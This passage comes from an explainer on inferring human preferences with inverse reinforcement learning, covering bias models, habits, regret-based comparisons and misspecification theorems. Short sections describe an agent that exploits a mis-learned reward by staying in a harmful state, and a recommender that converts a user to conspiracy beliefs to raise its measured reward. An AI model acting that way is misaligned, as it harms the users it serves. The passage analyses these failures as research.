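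The narrow aim makes the problem of mistakes much smaller, because the person can confirm what counts as one. If the car mentions route B and the commuter says "I had no idea", the car doesn't need a theory of her deeper values to identify the mistake. Christiano's main concern is that a capable machine could make far better long-term plans than any person, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He still thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it seems to. People commonly have the subgoals of staying in effective control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A machine that learned to serve these subgoals could help people with their larger questions without having to answer those questions first.

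But subgoals can be dangerous if a machine treats them as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper proves that, in one small environment, even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to the worst possible result.

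Suppose a goal is worth 20, and the only way to reach it is through an unpleasant state worth −1. After reaching the goal, the agent has to wait about 100 steps, worth 0 each, before it can try again. The full cycle earns 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the unpleasant state is +1, because people readily enter it on the way to the goal. If the agent can stay in that state, it earns 1 per step according to the learned reward, compared with 0.21 for the full cycle. It therefore stays there, and the person gets −1 at every step.

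Marklund and colleagues also show that the confusion can arise because people who compare short pieces of behavior tend to consider what each piece will lead to, while the usual learning method assumes that they count only the reward already received. The researchers cite a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely.

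Their theorem covers only the small example, and they leave a general version to later work. The theorem also describes a system that learns a reward once and then maximizes it with nobody watching. In the approach Christiano defends, the system keeps asking its users and leaves them in control, and someone who saw an assistant stuck on a ladder would presumably step in. So the result counts mainly against using narrow goals in systems that run unattended.

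### Preferences that change

All of these replies assume that the person's reward is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, θ can change at every step, and the assistant's actions can change it. There may then be no course of action that is best under every value of θ.

In the main example, a program can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. A program that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, because three exposures come to +100. If the program instead goes by his initial wishes, it doesn't show him the theories. But it would also keep an existing believer convinced, even if he would have dropped his beliefs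 on his own.

The planner-reward notation allows another description of Bob. Perhaps his wishes never changed, and the program only put him in a situation where he acts against them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences this way, as putting the person in a situation where their own behavior serves their reward badly. Both descriptions fit everything Bob does. An observer therefore needs a normative assumption to decide whether he changed his mind or lost his judgment, just as they need one to decide whether the driver likes the slow road.

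Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's successive reward functions should count, and find a flaw in each. Judging everything by the person's final wishes places no limit on how the assistant may shape them. Another rule privileges a single reward function, perhaps the one the person would have after correcting her biases, but someone has to choose it. The most cautious rule lets the assistant act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the only option.

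They suspect that no definitive standard exists, but they hope machines can still make acceptable trade-offs. People manage this when they help friends and children whose wishes change, even without a theory of whose wishes count. The objection is also much weaker over short periods. A commuter's taste in roads is unlikely to change by tomorrow, and a car that only suggests a route has little power to change it. The objection is strongest against recommender systems and chatbots that interact with the same person for months.

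### Preferences that are incomplete

People may also have no settled preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between facing a severe risk of poverty by staying in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good.

A Boltzmann model can't represent this. Suppose she would choose each country half the time, which in the model means they are worth the same to her. If the secure country then offers a grant worth 1 to her, the model predicts at β = 1 that she will choose that country with probability 0.731. But if the values are too different to compare, the grant may make no difference, and she remains evenly split. The model can fit this only by lowering β almost to zero, which would mean she chooses almost at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,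 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly warns that a fully rational person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look less than rational. The paper notes that the comparisons used to train AI systems generally force such choices.

One remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options. Another is to replace the single number with a range, or with a list of numbers, one for each thing the person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. In this model, people construct their preferences from reasons, so a machine given those reasons could better predict how someone would choose among unfamiliar options.

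They accept that a reward function is a useful approximation for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing a road to work, where drivers weigh travel time against scenery, is plausibly such a task. When richer descriptions are allowed, more of them fit the same behavior. In one of their examples, a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, or her utility function may assign a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases.

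## Human models that include systematic error, from 2016

Behavior alone can't show which of a person's actions are mistakes, so researchers have tried building a mistake that psychologists already know about into the planner, then inferring the reward as before. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for, and it may be wrong. If it is right, a person's consistent errors become evidence about her wishes, whereas the plain Boltzmann formula treats them as random slips.

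Most of these models keep the formula. They change the values that go into it, or the things the person is choosing between.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation and people who are wrong about the facts. It illustrates why this matters with someone who smokes every day but wants to quit, since a model can predict every cigarette and still fail to infer what this person values.

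Temptation is modeled as *hyperbolic discounting*. With an ordinary discount factor γ, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction, so a person never changes which of two rewards she prefers merely because both are closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so she would rather take $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

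Her plans also depend on whether she expects this to happen. A *naive* planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts her change of mind. In the formula, each action's value includes a forecast of the person's later choices, and the two types differ only in the delay used for that forecast. The delay keeps growing as the naive planner looks further ahead, but for the sophisticated planner it restarts from zero at each later choice.

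Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two walkers who have similar tastes. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path. The path passes a donut shop, and she ends up eating there, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated, goes to the café by a longer path that avoids the donut shop.

Suppose the nearer donut branch is 4 minutes from Alice's starting point, the branch on her path to the café is 5 minutes away, and the café is 8 minutes away. Let V be the full value of the café, D that of the donuts, and k = 1 per minute. Ignoring noise, she sets out for the café only if V/9 is more than D/5, so V is more than 1.8 times D. Four minutes later, the donuts are one minute away and the café is four. She stops for donuts only if D/2 is more than V/5, so V is less than 2.5 times D. Her change of course therefore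 implies that V is between 1.8 and 2.5 times D.

In practice, the observer doesn't know k, whether Alice is naive, or how noisy her choices are. Evans and colleagues' program infers all of these together with her preferences and her beliefs about which places are open. It starts from uniform priors and computes the posterior on a grid of values. The posterior for Alice's walk indicates that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy.

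False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. Suppose Beth's path leads past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Her path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

In another example, the same person eats donuts on two outings and goes to the café on one. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise, which makes its forecasts of her later choices vague. The 0.59 is close to even odds, however, and depends on the prior. It would be higher if the prior gave less weight to very noisy behavior.

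Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two outings that suggested the walker liked the café, followed by Alice's or Beth's path. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This supports the claim that the program reasons about such cases roughly as people do. But the walkers were fictional, as in the animations that Baker and colleagues used, so there were no real preferences to check the answer against.

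### What a known bias reveals

A walker who didn't discount the future and went straight to the café would show only that V is greater than D. Alice's inconsistency reveals more, provided the observer knows how she discounts. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, studied this effect across many biases. They start from the equation for optimal values,

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a) + γ V(s′)],

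and alter one part of it at a time. Replacing the maximum with a softer choice gives a noisy person. Shifting the probabilities P toward good outcomes gives an optimist. Changing how gains and losses count within r gives someone who hates losing, and changing the discounting or cutting off the calculation after a few steps gives someone short-sighted. Each altered equation yields a policy for every reward, so a program can invert it to infer rewards.

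In simulations, some biased people revealed more about their reward than a rational person did, as long as the program modeled their bias correctly. A bias can make people with different rewards act differently even when their optimal behavior would be the same. When the program treated the biased people as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than its prior.

The simulations gave the program the correct bias, which an observer of real people would have to work out. The results therefore show how much a correct model helps, but not how to get one.

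### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The driver who hadn't heard that the city had rerouted two roads kept taking A, and an observer who assumed that she knew would conclude that she liked the turn. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, propose a way to avoid this mistake. They assume that people act nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it, and they estimate that imagined world before inferring any wishes. The method has three steps:

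1. The person carries out several tasks whose rewards the researchers know.
2. The program searches for the transition probabilities that make her recorded actions most likely. The soft Bellman equation links these probabilities to her Q-values.
3. On a new task, the program uses the believed transitions in place of the real ones to infer her reward, or the state she is trying to reach next.

For example, suppose the driver isn't sure which road leads to the river. She believes with probability q that A leads there and B leads to the industrial estate, and with probability 1 − q that the reverse is true. If the river is worth R more to her than the estate and γ = 0.9, then at β = 1 her log-odds of taking A are 0.9 × R × (2q − 1).

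The researchers first have her drive at night, when neither place has any appeal of its own, and offer her a prize worth 1.11 to her if she ends up at the river, so R = 1.11. She takes A 62.2% of the time, for log-odds of 0.5, so q = 0.75. On ordinary mornings, with no prize, she takes A 73.1% of the time, for log-odds of 1. Given her doubts about the map, the river must be worth 2.22 more to her than the estate. An observer who assumed she was certain of the map would infer 1.11, half the true figure.

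A single known task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs if those beliefs can be anything, because the person might believe that every action they take leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, so that the same beliefs have to account for movements toward different goals. They can also restrict the beliefs to mix-ups between actions, such as expecting one button to have the effect of another. In principle the method could estimate beliefs and rewards together, but they report that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

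Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a video game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs about the game's physics that the program learned explained their actions better than the real physics did. The program then used these beliefs to help the players. If a player pressed a button expecting to drift left, the program chose whatever action would actually make the craft drift left.

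This assistance needed only the player's next intended position, not her reward. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference separately, with simulated people in a small grid world. Maximum entropy IRL learned accurate rewards when it used the estimated beliefs and failed when it assumed that people knew the real transitions. The evidence from real players therefore supports using the model to predict and assist people, but the evidence that it improves reward inference comes from simulations.

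People also have beliefs about what others will do. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 102 people to move a figure across a grid past a virtual robot. They told each person whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase them, and checked that participants understood. They tuned the parameters of a Boltzmann model on ten participants, and used it to try to infer from the others' movements what each person expected the robot to do. The inferences were correct 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

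When it made errors, it mostly confused robots that were equally safe to pass, such as the one that stood still and the one with a fixed destination, because people walk past these two in much the same way. Contrary to what Brooks and Szafir expected, modeling these beliefs did not make it easier to infer where each person was going. A program that treated the robot as a fixed obstacle identified the goal about as well. Modeling a person's beliefs helps to infer her goal only if people with different goals could act alike because their beliefs differ.

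### Similar options counted as separate ones

The Boltzmann formula gives every option its own weight, however alike the options are. This caused the problem with the red and blue buses, and it is worse for movements, because a person reaching for a cup could follow any of countless paths that differ by a millimeter. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide each path's weight by the number of paths similar to it:

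P(ζ) ∝ exp(β R(ζ)) / Σ_ζ′ s(ζ, ζ′).

Here R(ζ) is the total reward of path ζ, and s measures how similar two paths are in their features, from 1 for identical paths down toward 0 as they differ more. Each path counts as similar to itself, so a path with no near neighbors keeps its full weight. In the example where routes 1 and 2 differ only at the end, if s = 1 for that pair, the formula gives route 3 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. If s = 0.8, route 3 gets 0.47.

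The correction also affects the inferred reward. Suppose nine almost identical lanes run along the river and one fast road runs inland, and a commuter takes a river lane on half her mornings. At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula can fit this only if each lane is worth 2.2 less than the fast road, because the nine lanes would otherwise attract nine times as many trips as the road. An observer using that formula would conclude she dislikes the river, while one using the corrected formula would conclude she is indifferent, which is more plausible if she thinks of the lanes as a single option.

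Bobu and colleagues found that their formula explained people's choices between paths better than the Boltzmann formula did. It also made inference more accurate in small artificial problems where they knew the true reward. They then applied it to people's demonstrations with a robotic arm. The result depends on how the analyst measures similarity. If the features leave out a difference between the lanes that matters to the commuter, the formula will group together options that she considers quite different.

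### People who overlook things

A driver may know exactly what ice does and still fail to notice a patch of it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a person who picks a few objects to pay attention to, then plans perfectly in a world that contains only those. Before setting out, she chooses a set of objects C with probability proportional to

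exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C)).

V(s, π_C) is the reward she can really expect if she plans with only the objects in C, |C| is the number of objects, and H is her bias. A driver from North Dakota might have a positive bias toward noticing ice, and a driver from southern California might have a negative one.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice raises a driver's expected reward by 4. Paying attention costs 1, so the advantage is 3, and without bias she notices the ice with probability 0.953. A bias of −10 reduces that to about 0.001. If noticing a parked car raises her expected reward by 40, she will see it even with the same bias, because the advantage is still 29. Biases about dangerous obstacles are therefore harder to detect than biases about harmless ones. Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover their biases from 125 trips each. The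 program recovered biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well, but not those about parked cars.

They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver's behavior by inferring an unusual reward. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model that assumed full attention but allowed extra rewards for driving on ice and adjustable noise and discounting. The fitted model sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly used the first of two icy gaps between cones, whereas the simulated driver crossed both about equally often.

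A more flexible reward could have done better. The log-policy reward would reproduce how often the driver took each action at each point on the road, though it would only copy her. It would still miss a pattern in her trips. She decides what to notice once, at the start of each trip, so overlooking the ice affects everything she does on that trip. A Boltzmann policy cannot link her later actions to her earlier ones.

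The method also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The program recovered three attention biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving. The drivers were again simulated, and the program was given their reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing on real drivers, and inferring rewards and biases together, to later work.

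### Choosing a habit once

Someone who drives to work each morning probably doesn't make a new decision every day. Laidlaw and Dragan discuss a person who can walk to the office by three routes and has taken route A four days in a row, even though route B is the best. If the observer already knows that she wants to get to the office quickly, the Boltzmann formula gives the same forecast for the fifth day as for the first, with B the most likely, but most people would bet on A.

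Their Boltzmann policy distribution applies the formula to whole policies instead of single choices or paths:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that someone following policy π can expect. The person draws one policy, with better policies exponentially more likely, and then keeps to it. The observer doesn't know which policy she drew, but every action she takes is evidence about it. The forecast for her next action averages over the policies that remain plausible:

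p(a_t | history) = ∫ π(a_t | s_t) p(π | history) dπ.

Because the past reveals the policy, earlier actions help predict later ones, including actions in states the person hasn't visited yet.

The commuter from the earlier examples shows how much this changes. Suppose she has one of two habits, "usually A" or "usually B", and departs from it one morning in ten. If she values scenery, βJ is higher by 1 for "usually A", and if she values speed, it is higher by 1 for "usually B". She therefore falls into the habit that suits her with probability 0.731 and into the other with probability 0.269. (J adds up the rewards of all future mornings, so β has to be smaller here than in the daily model. If the better route is worth 1 more each morning and γ = 0.9, the two habits differ by 8 in J, and β is 0.125.)

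The observer now sees her take A on four mornings. A person with the habit "usually A" does this with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and a person with the habit "usually B" does so with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. If she values scenery, the total probability of four A's is 0.731 × 0.656 + 0.269 × 0.0001 = 0.480. If she values speed, it is 0.269 × 0.656 + 0.731 × 0.0001 = 0.177. The odds in favor of scenery are only 2.7 to 1. If each morning were an independent choice at β = 1, the odds would be 2.718⁴, or about 55 to 1.

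| Mornings on A | Odds for scenery, if each day is a new choice | Odds for scenery, if she chose a habit once | Forecast of A, new choices | Forecast of A, habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.607 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.723 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.900 |

With the habit model, the forecast quickly becomes accurate, but the evidence about what she wants never exceeds 2.7 to 1, because twenty mornings on A are evidence of only one decision. Even an observer who knows that she values speed will forecast A with probability 0.9 after the fourth morning.

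The habit model also makes long unbroken runs more likely. Under it, a scenery lover has a 0.089 probability of taking A on 20 mornings in a row, compared with about 0.002 under the daily model.

The observer needs to see other choices to get back to 55 to 1. If the commuter also drives to the gym, her mother's house and the supermarket, and each trip offers the same trade-off, four separately formed habits that all favor scenery provide as much evidence as four independent mornings did. An assistant can therefore learn more about what she wants from a week of varied errands than from a year of commutes.

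### Computing a distribution over policies

Realistic tasks are harder to handle than the commuter with two habits, because a policy assigns probabilities to actions in thousands of states and the observer needs a distribution over all such policies. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate this distribution with a neural network that takes the state s and a list of random numbers z, called a *latent vector*, and outputs action probabilities. Each z gives a different policy, so drawing a random z represents drawing a random person.

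In one example, a simulated figure repeatedly walks around an obstacle to an apple tree and back to a basket. When the latent vector z had two numbers, training made one control which way the figure goes around the obstacle on the way out, and the other which way it returns. After the figure has gone around once, the observer can rule out many values of z and predict the next trip.

The training has to make good policies likely while keeping them varied. The distance between the network's distribution and the true one is smallest when the network maximizes

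E[β J(π)] + H,

where H is the entropy of the distribution over policies. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can raise the first term. Nobody can compute the second directly in so many dimensions, so Laidlaw and Dragan estimate it with another network, a *discriminator*. It looks at short stretches of behavior and learns to distinguish policies produced by the first network from policies drawn from a fixed base distribution. When it can easily tell them apart, the first network has drifted too far from the base, and training penalizes it.

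The base distribution describes which policies are plausible before considering the reward, and its parameter α controls how consistent people are. At low α, most policies almost always choose the same action in a given state. At high α, they choose more randomly, so past actions are less useful for predicting future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan use α = 0.2 for most of their experiments. The analyst's choice of α therefore partly determines how stable people's habits are in the model.

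They tried two forecasting methods. One estimates the posterior over z after each action. The other samples 50,000 policies, simulates each one playing the game, and trains a sequence model of the kind used for text to predict the next action from everything before it. The second method can pick up more complicated patterns and predicted better. Both methods need the reward but no recordings of people.

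### Real players in Overcooked

The main test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together and get points for delivering it, so the reward is clear. Laidlaw and Dragan took existing recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens, each for about three minutes, and used several models to predict every action from what the player had done so far.

In all three kitchens, neither Boltzmann rationality nor a model that played optimally predicted the players better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as behavior cloning, which was trained on many recordings of other people in the same kitchens. Some players took the same poor action whenever they returned to a certain situation. The Boltzmann policy distribution soon began to predict this action, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a better one.

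An appendix qualifies this result. Most of the recorded actions consist of standing still, so a model can score well by predicting it often. Laidlaw and Dragan tested a version that assumed random policies and ignored the reward. With all actions included, it appeared to rival the best models. When they removed the actions in which players stood still, it predicted badly. Boltzmann rationality did better than before but still worse than the new model, which was slightly less accurate than behavior cloning.

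The claim that Boltzmann rationality is no better than chance holds for the full recordings, but much of the failure occurs because the model doesn't predict that people will stand around. The researchers also set β without human data, choosing the noisiest value at which the simulated players still scored points. Fitting β to people might have helped the Boltzmann model somewhat, but it could not have made the model learn from a player's repeated mistakes.

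The comparison does show that knowing the reward helps, since the version with random policies updated its forecasts in the same way and lacked only the reward. A network trained from scratch to clone each player's actions as they came in also generally did worse than the new model.

Laidlaw and Dragan then tested whether the model helps a machine work with a person. They trained artificial partners to cooperate with players drawn from each human model, and evaluated them with a simulated player cloned from recordings they had set aside. Partners trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution scored consistently higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and came close to partners trained with a cloned player. Giving the partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, although the point of the model was to adapt to individual players. Laidlaw and Dragan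 suspect this is because partners with memory are difficult to train. The test included no real people, but earlier research had found that scores with this kind of simulated player correlate well with scores with people.

### Does better prediction give better rewards?

Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to improve reward inference too, but they did not test this. They argued that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behavior when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from that behavior.

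The argument is plausible but has a gap. Inference compares candidate rewards with each other, so the true reward only needs to explain the behavior better than the others do. A model that predicts most actions badly could still rank the rewards correctly. A model can also predict actions well while adding little information about the reward. The habit model predicts the commuter much better, mainly because it learns her habit, which contains little information about what she wants. It helps inference by avoiding false confidence. If she values speed and fell into the habit of taking A, the daily model favors the wrong answer by 55 to 1 after four mornings, and the habit model by only 2.7 to 1.

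No one appears to have published a test since. A test would require either a policy distribution for every candidate reward or one network that also takes the reward as input. It would also require recordings of people whose real wishes the researchers know. Overcooked would be a natural place to start, because a program could try to infer the value of a delivered soup from how people play.

A follow-up, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), replaces the constant β in Boltzmann rationality with a function of the state, β(s), so that a person can be skilled in some situations and clumsy in others. Lerner planned to compare this model with both Boltzmann rationality and the Boltzmann policy distribution on predicting actions in Overcooked, and to test whether it infers rewards and goals more accurately than Boltzmann rationality. Lerner reports running none of these experiments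 except a preliminary check on simulated data.

Lerner points out that the ambiguity between β and the size of the reward now arises separately in every state. A driver who chooses almost at random at a certain junction may be bad at choosing there or may not care which way she goes. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill. If others choose carefully at the junction, the choice matters and she is probably bad at it. This works for a game whose stated rules give the players a common goal, but commuters don't all share one.

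### Judging clips by regret

One change to a human model did get a test on both prediction and inferred rewards. It concerns people who compare two short clips of behavior and say which is better, the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge how well the agent in the clip decided. Their measure is *regret*, the amount of value lost through poor decisions. When outcomes are certain, and leaving out discounting, the regret of a clip is

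V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from there on.

Suppose each minute of driving has a reward of −1, and two clips each show one minute of driving that starts 5 minutes from the destination. In the first clip, the driver ends up 4 minutes away. In the second, she drives the wrong way and ends up 6 minutes away. Both clips have a total reward of −1, so the usual formula predicts that people will be evenly split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−1 − 4) = 0 and the second a regret of −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2. At β = 1, the regret formula predicts that 88% will prefer the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would say.

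Regret also makes it easier to identify the reward. If all clips are one minute long, adding 2 to the reward for every minute doesn't change how their total rewards compare. But it turns a reward of -1 per minute into a reward of 1, and someone rewarded for every minute on the road would never want to arrive. Comparisons by regret would reveal the difference, because they depend on whether arriving is good. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret are enough to find a reward with the same optimal behavior as the true one, and that the usual formula lacks this guarantee in several settings.

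They then collected comparisons from people who had learned the rules of a simple delivery game. The regret formula predicted these comparisons better than the usual formula, and the rewards inferred with it led to policies that performed better under the game's real rules. Among the models described here, this is the strongest evidence that a more realistic human model can improve both predictions of what people do and inferences about what they want. The researchers could obtain this evidence because they knew the true reward.

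A later paper by Knox and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers use the usual formula. When outcomes are certain, a clip's regret is the sum, over its steps, of how much worse each action was than the best one. The usual formula also adds up a number for each step, so it can fit the comparisons perfectly by assigning each action this shortfall as its reward. In the driving example, the reward is 0 for driving toward the destination and −2 for driving away.

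An agent trained on these numbers still drives correctly, since shaping doesn't affect optimal behavior in the same environment. But if the destination moves across town, the learned reward will still penalize driving away from the old destination. The developers' model would have predicted every comparison correctly, even though the reward they inferred with it was wrong in other environments.

The regret formula also has a weakness, because its V* term assumes that the person judging a clip knows the best way to continue from its last frame. The players in the delivery game had learned the rules, but someone comparing two pieces of legal advice may not know what following each would lead to. Their mistaken beliefs would then distort the inferred reward, much as the driver's uncertainty about the map did.

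### People who are still learning what they like

All the models so far describe a person whose errors stay the same. But errors can change as a person learns what she likes, as when a film fan samples many genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's actions while she learns, when the observer can't see how much she enjoyed them.

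They first assume only that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average loss per decision, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. Without further assumptions, the observer can learn which option is best for her and nothing more. The proof uses a person who always takes route A. She has no regret whether she likes A much more than B or likes them equally. Any guess the observer makes about the difference will be wrong in at least one of these cases, and more data won't help.

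By contrast, finding the best option is easy. The observer can assume that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she did last and 0 for anything else. The total loss from acting on this guess is at most 1 more than her own. This is the same reward as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, and acting on it only copies her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that it might not be very useful in practice, since an assistant may need a reward that still leads to good behavior in a different environment.

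The observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of each option's value, and those estimates approach the truth. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula. For two routes, A and B, the estimated difference in value is (1/β) log(share of A / share of B).

Suppose A is worth 1 more to the newcomer than B, and β = 1. For her first 20 mornings she thinks the routes are equal and takes each half the time, and then she discovers the difference. After 100 mornings, she will have taken A on about 68% of them, and the observer will estimate a difference of 0.78. After 1,000 mornings, the estimate will be 0.98, because the first 20 mornings still count but are a smaller share of the total.

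Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. The observer's error comes partly from chance variation in a limited number of choices and partly from the person's own early mistakes. If her mistakes add up to roughly the square root of the number of choices, both parts shrink on average at about one over that square root, apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weaker if she rarely chooses one of them. The paper reports no experiments with people.

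The guarantees also don't cover the commuter who drives A because nobody has told her about B. If B would suit her better, she loses the same amount every morning, so she isn't a no-regret learner. She also never tries B, so her estimate of its value never improves.

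## How far errors in the human model distort the inferred reward, from 2017

No model of a person is exactly right, and even a small error can badly distort the inferred reward. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give an example in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if a small error about how the work leads to the goal makes it wrong on two days, it is only 98% accurate. An analyst who chooses the more accurate model will therefore be wrong about what she wants.

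More detailed data might favor the better explanation, since people who work toward a goal probably work differently from people who enjoy the work. Steinhardt and Evans take this objection seriously but point to language modeling, where models that mostly treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on the tree structure of grammar, which linguists had expected to do well.

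The other example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort whenever she does it, and the finished paper loses a little value with each day of delay. A rational person would therefore write it on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the last. After she has waited six days, a model that assumes noisy optimality gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it, the model treats her behavior on all nine days as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

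### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the human model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true parameter θ* and the inferred one, θ̃. For the error in the model they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real policy π* and the assumed policy π̃:

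D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σₐ π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)].

The divergence is 0 if the two policies agree, and infinite if the person sometimes does something that the model considers impossible.

For example, a driver can turn toward a café, which she reaches at once, or toward a park, which is one step further. The observer knows that the café is worth 1 to her and wants to infer the park's value R, which could be anything from 0 to 3. The true value is R = 1.5, but she is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the park is worth 0.75 to her at the junction. At β = 1, she picks the café with probability 0.562. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To fit her choices, he needs 0.9 × R = 0.75, so he infers R = 0.83 and concludes that she likes the park less than the café.

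With the true R = 1.5, his model would have given the café a probability of 0.413 instead of 0.562, a divergence of 0.045. Hong and colleagues call this the *weighted* divergence. It uses only the true reward parameter and averages over the states the person visits. Their *worst-case* divergence is the largest value over all states and all reward parameters in the family, which here is 0.147, at R = 3.

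### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any recorded data and any limit ε, however small, there is a possible person whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε but whose true reward parameter is far from the inferred one. Every recorded action is also the most likely one for this person, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

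According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters in the family. That constant is slightly too strong, because no point in the range is that far from an inferred value in the middle. But the construction allows an error of at least half the width of the range, which is still large.

The proof constructs a person to fit the observed data. Suppose a driver can choose any speed from 0 to 1, and θ is near 1 if she likes driving fast and near 0 if she likes driving slowly. The observer records a single choice, the top speed, and infers that θ is near 1. Now suppose the driver likes driving slowly but has an odd attraction to the recorded speed, which makes speeds in a window 10⁻¹² wide containing it a billion times more likely. She picks a speed in the window on no more than about one drive in a thousand, so her divergence from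 the model stays below about 0.02, and a narrower window would reduce it further. Yet the recorded speed is her single most likely choice, and the observer infers the opposite of what she wants.

Hong and colleagues don't expect to find such a driver in practice. She is biased toward exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, and slightly faster or slower speeds are extremely unlikely by comparison. The proof also starts from the data and constructs a driver to fit them. If we instead start with this driver and watch her for a week, she will almost certainly drive slowly.

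### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The second theorem averages over the data the person would actually produce, and it requires *strong log-concavity*. This means that for every state and action, log π(a | s; θ) as a function of θ bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The function then has a single peak, so once an action becomes less likely as θ increases, it can't become more likely again. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

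Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence.

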